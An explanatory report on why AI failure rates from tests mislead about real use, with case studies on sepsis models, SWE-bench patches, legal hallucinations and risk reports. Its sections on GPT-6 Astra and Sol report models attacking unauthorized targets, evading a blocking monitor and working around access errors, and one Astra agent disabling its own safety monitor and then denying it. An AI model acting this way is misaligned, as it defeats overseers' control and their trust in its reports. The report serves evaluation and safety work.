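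Dividing test rates by a fixed factor doesn't reliably predict rates in use, because the ratio between the two ranges from 60 to 1,230 across categories and also changes between models. In the hate category, the ratio was about 1,030 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1 and 120 for GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had converted GPT-5.2's test result with GPT-5.1's ratio, it would have predicted 5 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 17.8. One likely reason for the falling ratio is that OpenAI chose test prompts on which earlier models had failed, so a later model may improve more on these prompts than on others.

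The assistant's severe failure rate of 4% on difficult medical prompts is just as hard to interpret. The maker would expect from about 320 to 6,600 severe failures a month, depending on which ratio from the table it used.

A small random sample is enough to reveal an overstatement of this size. If 1,000 ordinary replies contain no violent content, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.3%, which rules out 16.9%. Finding the behavior that the difficult prompts missed takes a much larger sample. OpenAI would need about 65,000 ordinary replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of extremist content.

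Test inputs that differ from those in use can also make results look too good, as Vectara's old articles did. Hospitals had this problem with a much simpler kind of AI, a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model comes from Epic, a company that sells software for electronic health records. The usual measure for such a model is the *AUC*, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

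In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the first version of the sepsis model, which performed well below the developer's figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in independent tests of that version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, although hospitals can differ in their patients and in how staff record measurements. The second version, released in November 2022, trains on local data instead, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Those are much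 better than the first version's, but performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alerts, only a small share of which were correct.

A model can have a high AUC and still give mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases and also goes off for 15% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 5% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones, so 22% of alerts are correct. If only 2% of patients develop it, 10% of alerts are correct.

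The measured success rate also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. The model updates a patient's score throughout the stay, and many researchers evaluate it by patient, for example by using only the highest score. A high score can then count as a success even if it came after doctors had started treatment. Evaluating each prediction separately avoids this.

A hospital can find these problems before it relies on the alerts by running the model on its own patients and comparing the scores with later diagnoses. According to the four-system study, every institution that adopts the model should validate it locally. The hospital should first choose a definition of sepsis, because the result may depend on it.

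### A grader that misses what matters

Developers often measure a model's coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.

To compare automatic tests with maintainers' judgment, METR had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

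Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic one. Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, and these should count as failures under any definition.

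The size of the gap is less certain than METR's intervals indicate, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human-written patches, and its Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%. A model with 34% approval could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. The maintainers were also making hypothetical decisions about old problems, and the models had no chance to revise a patch after criticism, as a human contributor would. METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results do not describe current models.

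Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in these projects can be too strict because they are meant to check one specific change, not every valid solution. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 of the problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one, so these errors were too few to cancel out the bad patches that passed.

The assistant's 5% failure rate for code came from human graders. If it had come from automatic tests, and the people who asked for the code had rejected half of what passed, the failure rate would be 5% + 0.5 × 95%, or 52.5%. That is 1.3 million conversations a month instead of 125,000. The true figure is probably much lower, because many people ask a chatbot for short scripts that nobody else has to maintain. The maker could check by asking people similar to its users to judge 50 pieces of code that had passed. This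 would measure the share they reject to within about 14 percentage points, precise enough to reveal a problem of this size.

In legal research, vendors and users disagreed about what to count as a failure. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters said retrieving documents before answering cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for these claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested three of the companies' tools on 202 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered the questions in advance so they could not pick the ones that produced errors. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

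| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often across all questions, but a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was more than twice as likely to contain a hallucination as one from Lexis+ AI. An answer is incomplete if the tool refused or gave no sources for its main points.

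Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool cited a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation was free of hallucination if that means only that it linked to a real document, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have been wrong about the judge and the case.

Some of the difference between the tools comes from length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw had more chances to make a mistake per answer. If errors were independent and equally likely at every word, Westlaw's rate at 219 words would be about 22% instead of 33%, closing roughly two-thirds of its gap with Lexis+ AI.

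None of these figures is the error rate lawyers met in practice. Magesh and colleagues wrote deliberately challenging questions, and they state that their result is not an unbiased estimate for real queries, whose mix only the vendors know. But trick questions don't explain the errors, since the tools were most accurate on the 22 questions with a false premise and did worse on the kinds of question closest to lawyers' ordinary work. The 95% interval around 17% runs from 13% to 23%, so "nearly zero" was wrong at least for questions like these. The tests ran from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version, so the table is not a sound basis for choosing a tool today.

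The vendors could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by having a lawyer check 20 answers against the cited cases. If 17% of answers contain a hallucination, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 does.

### A person between the model and the outcome

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave language models descriptions of medical cases, and also had members of the public work through the same cases with a model's help. The models did well alone, but the people using them did not. The models dated from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a test of the model alone would not show whether they are.

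Good advice can fail to help for two reasons: the user may leave out something important, or may not act on a correct answer. Suppose the assistant gives the right advice in 95% of medical emergencies when the description is complete. Users omit a decisive symptom 40% of the time, and the advice is then right only half the time. One in five people who get the right advice do not follow it. If nobody who gets wrong advice does the right thing anyway, the share of people who do the right thing is

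(0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%) × 0.8 = 62%.

The maker would report a failure rate of 5%, or 250 of the 5,000 emergencies a month, while 1,920 people did the wrong thing.

Replaying real conversations would not reveal most of this. The replay would include users' incomplete messages, but a grader could not know what users had left out, so a reply that suited the listed symptoms would pass. The conversation also ends before the person decides what to do. The assistant's maker would have to run an experiment like the Oxford one, in which the researchers know each case's full details and record what each participant decides. Fifty participants would be enough to detect a drop from 95% to 62%. A second group without the assistant would show whether it helped, because people may do even worse without it.

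### A different environment

A test may leave out instructions or software that the model runs with in real use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in workplace programs such as email and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without its confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval and is on by default for users.

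| Tasks with a harmful or unauthorized outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

A test without the policy would overstate Sol's failure rate under the default setup by more than a factor of two. It would also make Astra look 5.5 times as safe as Sol, when Astra is 2.7 times as safe with the policy. An unrealistic environment can also hide failures. For example, OpenAI's replay underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

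Astra's best-known safety result also depends on the environment. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for Sol. The test uses ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which a model must break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI picked the hardest exercises and placed a second flag in a nearby system that the model could break into more easily but had no permission to attack. It designed the test after earlier models misbehaved while working on difficult ExploitGym problems, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

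Sol's rate varies between OpenAI's publications. The system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning setting, and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's rate is 0% in all of them. Sol solved the assigned problem in 0.3% of its runs on the updated version, which requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had no failures in 286 independent runs, a rough 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1%.

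OpenAI's other tests of whether the models respect restrictions gave a wider range of results.

| Behavior | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a system outside the authorized target | 0% | 48–60% |
| Retrying or evading after a reviewing model blocked an action | 0% | 5% |
| Following unauthorized instructions on a message board | 0% | 52% |
| Working around a warning or an access error | 19% | 64% |

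The last test mostly covers low-stakes situations, but it shows that Astra does not always stop at a barrier. Astra also attacked outside targets in 12% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. Evaluation awareness may raise or lower these rates.

Astra has also overstepped its authority in real work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an Astra agent at OpenAI removed its own monitor on October 6, 2026, while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider this one of its most severe incidents.

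This incident does not contradict the 0%, because the agent did not attack an outside system, and a rate can't be calculated from one event without a count of tasks. It is consistent with OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, in which the monitor flagged a severe action in about one of every 1,600 Astra runs. OpenAI counts disabling a monitoring system as a severe action. Incidents with other models are not evidence of Astra's rate. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Sol, another of its models, was responsible for two of 19 out-of-scope events in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that began in July 2026.

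Changing one feature of the environment at a time would have shown under which conditions the 0% rate holds. In the UK institute's simulation, a more explicit ban on internet access nearly eliminated Astra's attacks. Before letting the assistant manage medical appointments, its maker could run similar tests in a copy of the appointment system. It could forbid cancellations, leave them unmentioned, or have the system return an error, each with and without the product's usual instructions. If there were no failures in 500 independent runs of each of the six combinations, the upper bound on the failure rate for each would be 0.6%.

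### How often test rates mislead

These cases cannot show how common such gaps are, because researchers and journalists mostly write about the striking ones. Suppose 1% of AI products have a serious gap between their failure rates in tests and in use, and those products are 50 times as likely as others to be the subject of a published study. About a third of published studies would then report a serious gap.

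Access also affects which cases become known. Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test Westlaw's tool, and gave them access only after they had published their first results. The tool had the highest hallucination rate in their table, a result that would be missing if the company had kept refusing.

A better estimate requires researchers to fix a list of forecasts, including the dull ones, before they know the outcomes. Williams and colleagues' comparison for GPT-5.4 comes closest to this, with 20 categories of behavior. The forecast was off by more than a factor of two in five of them, each time too low. If only the calculator hacking result had been published, the method would have looked much worse. But the comparison covers a single model from a single company, and its method copies real use as closely as possible. A narrow proxy task such as summarizing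 would probably give less accurate forecasts.

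## Wording the claim and checking it after release

The assistant's maker now has a failure rate of 2.5% on test summaries and an estimate for most other uses. It still has to describe these results to readers who won't see the calculations.

### Three ways to state the result

Readers can judge a published rate only if they know what counted as a failure, whether the unit was a claim, a response or a conversation, and how often the grader was wrong. They also need the population and dates of the sample, an interval, the share of use that nobody measured, and any assumption that extends the rate to other cases. A company that wants a short slogan might leave all of this out:

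> Our assistant is 97.5% accurate.

The figure comes from 1,000 summaries, but readers will apply it to everything the assistant does. They would then expect less than half as many failures as graders' samples of live use suggest. A claim about summaries alone is much easier to defend:

> In June 2026, reviewers read version 7's summaries of 1,000 documents we chose, most of them short. They found an unsupported statement in 2.5% of the summaries (95% interval 1.5% to 3.5%). A second reviewer changed 4 of the 1,000 verdicts. We do not know the rate for users' own documents, and this result does not cover other uses.

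This version needs almost no assumptions because it only describes a test. To cover all use, the maker has to start from the stratified estimate:

> In September 2026, between 4.8% and 11.8% of conversations with version 7 contained a failure, as our published grading guide defines it. Reviewers graded 2,000 conversations from random samples of summaries, factual questions, code and advice. Two reviewers graded 200 of these separately and disagreed on 6. We did not grade the 5% of conversations that fit none of these uses, but we counted them all as failures in the upper figure. We expect the range to hold in later months only if people keep using version 7 in much the same way.

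Readers can use the disagreement rate to work out how much the reviewers' mistakes matter. If two reviewers err independently and equally often, disagreement on 3% of conversations means each is wrong on about 1.5%. If all those mistakes went in the same direction, the estimated failure rate would be off by another 1.5 percentage points, which the range does not include.

### Committing to a forecast

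The claim about version 7 doesn't cover version 8. Suppose the maker replays conversations with the new version and forecasts that failures in the four measured uses will make up 5.0% of all conversations with version 8. Before the release, the maker should finalize the forecast, the grading instructions and the sampling plan, and give a dated copy to someone outside the company. Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and also registered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment, beyond those on their list, would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

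The maker also has to decide in advance how large an error would make it withdraw the claim. It might grade 2,000 conversations after release and withdraw the forecast if the four uses contribute more than 6.0%. If the forecast is exactly right, the maker will still withdraw it about 1.5% of the time because of sampling error. If the true figure is 7.0%, the maker will withdraw it about 97% of the time. If the maker instead chooses the limit after seeing a result of 6.3%, it can easily persuade itself that this is close enough.

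The grading instructions and the grading model must stay the same, and people need to check a new sample of the grader's verdicts on version 8's replies. If the maker adopts a better grader, it should run both graders on the same conversations for a while so it can compare the old rates with the new ones.

The sample should also cover several weeks. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

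### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

For rare failures, two reasonable scores can disagree about which forecast was better. Suppose one team forecasts 1 severe failure in 100,000 conversations and another forecasts 4. After release, people check 10,000 conversations and find none. Jeffreys smoothing turns that zero into a rate of 0.5/10,001, or about 5 in 100,000, so the first forecast is off by a factor of 5 and the second by a factor of 1.25.

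Finding no failures slightly supports the first team's lower forecast, because the chance of that result was 90% under the first forecast and 67% under the second. The multiplicative error ranks the second team higher because the half failure that smoothing adds outweighs the data. The negative log-likelihood uses the raw count, so it correctly ranks the first team higher. With 100,000 conversations without a failure, both scores would rank the first team higher.

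When likelihood scores are averaged over several kinds of failure, the average mostly reflects the common ones, because the penalty for being off by a given factor is proportional to how common the failure is. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, the 2.5x error on fabricated facts added about 40% more to the average penalty than the 21x error on calculator hacking. The penalty is also almost five times as large for a tenfold overestimate as for a tenfold underestimate, although a safety team would usually worry more about the underestimate.

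The maker could therefore use likelihood to choose between forecasting methods for the same failure, and publish the multiplicative error with the raw counts once it has seen ten or more failures. With fewer, it can set a limit on the count. For a forecast of 1 in 100,000, it might check 100,000 conversations and withdraw the forecast if it finds four or more severe failures. Under this rule, it would withdraw a correct forecast 2% of the time, and would fail to withdraw a forecast about 27% of the time if the true rate were five times higher.

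### How estimates age

An estimate goes out of date even when the model stays the same, because users start asking about new things. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated examples, including biomedical questions, patents and legal citations. They scored each model for each year or month, then tested how well earlier scores predicted later ones. Prediction error grew steadily with the age of the score, and the largest errors grew most.

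Developers usually pool examples from all dates into one average. Using only the latest score instead reduced the average prediction error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. Methods that modelled the whole series of monthly scores reduced it further. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using the latest month reduced the error by 45% compared with the pooled average. Predictions from 12-month-old scores had more than twice the error of predictions from the previous month's scores.

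Two GPT-5.6 models scored lower on more recent examples of predicting scientific citations but higher on more recent questions about the news. A developer therefore can't correct an old estimate by assuming that performance has declined.

These were scores on tasks with known answers, and most of the datasets had more than 10,000 examples. The assistant's monthly sample of 2,000 conversations is noisier, so using only the latest month might discard too much information. Suppose the true failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month and each monthly estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points. The latest month's estimate would typically miss the next month's rate by 0.54 points, an average of the last two months by 0.46, and an average of the last six by 0.73. If the rate were not changing, the six-month average would typically miss by 0.20 points.

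Thomas and colleagues leave when to re-evaluate to future work, and there is no obvious expiry date for an estimate when error rises smoothly. The maker can set a date from its own records. At 0.2 points a month, the change in the error rate would equal the estimate's sampling margin of about 1 point after five months. Small monthly samples would show whether the rate is changing faster than that. A new model or an important new feature needs a new estimate straight away.

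### A published risk claim

Some of the most important safety claims contain no rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to support its conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend). One is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting it use only the weaker terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires them to be at least partly independent. Models that recognized tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the assessment of the current models and the company's experience with earlier ones.

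METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If a method would probably have produced the same answer for a dangerous model, its result should barely change the estimate of the risk.

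Agreement that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe no longer applies once a stronger model arrives, even if nothing else has changed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had argued in an earlier report that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. If low risk depends mainly on weak capabilities, that scope needs a capability limit that outsiders can test.

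In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence. A company could report rates for some parts of its risk argument, such as the share of severe actions its monitor caught in a test of 300 planted cases. Outsiders could repeat that test, although planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones.

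### What outside evaluators need to see

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument supported the conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

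To check the assistant's rate, an evaluator would need the grading instructions, the reviewers' verdicts, the frozen forecast and a random sample of conversations that the evaluator, not the company, selected. If privacy rules kept the conversations inside the company, the evaluator could choose the sample and read it there. If the evaluator regraded 300 conversations and agreed with every verdict, the reviewers' error rate would be below 1%, at 95% confidence. Errors near that limit could still move a failure rate of 5.8% by about a percentage point.

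The evaluator also needs a list of all the logs, including any that the company left out of its count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered this set while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

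The first search, which covered cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, found about 2 incidents per 100,000 transcripts. The last, which included many other kinds of work, found less than 1 per 100 million. Neither is a rate for ordinary use, and readers need the number of transcripts as well as the number of incidents to calculate either one.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The update also lists what evaluators need, including expertise in how tests can go wrong and independence from the company, which rules out owning its shares. With deeper access, METR reviewed another part of the risk report, about AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic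 risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers may still be unable to check what an evaluator saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Failure rates should be easier to publish than such evidence, because a company can release counts and grading instructions without revealing private conversations or how it trains its models.

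### Current rules and standards

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Mukundan and colleagues explain that these duties cover testing, accuracy, assumptions about what the data measure, and information for the organizations that deploy a system. Developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but the Act does not prescribe one metric for every system. The duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and many uses of a general assistant would fall outside them.

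Voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is closer to the problem of applying a failure rate measured in one use to another. NIST asks developers to show before deployment that a system is valid and reliable, to document their assumptions, and to respond when people use the system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

Mukundan and colleagues go further and propose a "Validity Case" for each claim that an institution relies on. The institution would state the claim, its evidence and its limits, and specify what it would do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the permitted use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering decisions that relied on it.

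For the assistant, this means setting a separate limit for each use. If the failure rate for advice doubled from 6% to 12%, the overall rate would rise only from 5.0% to 5.9%, still under the 6.0% limit. Without a separate limit for advice, the maker would not know to withdraw its claim about advice.
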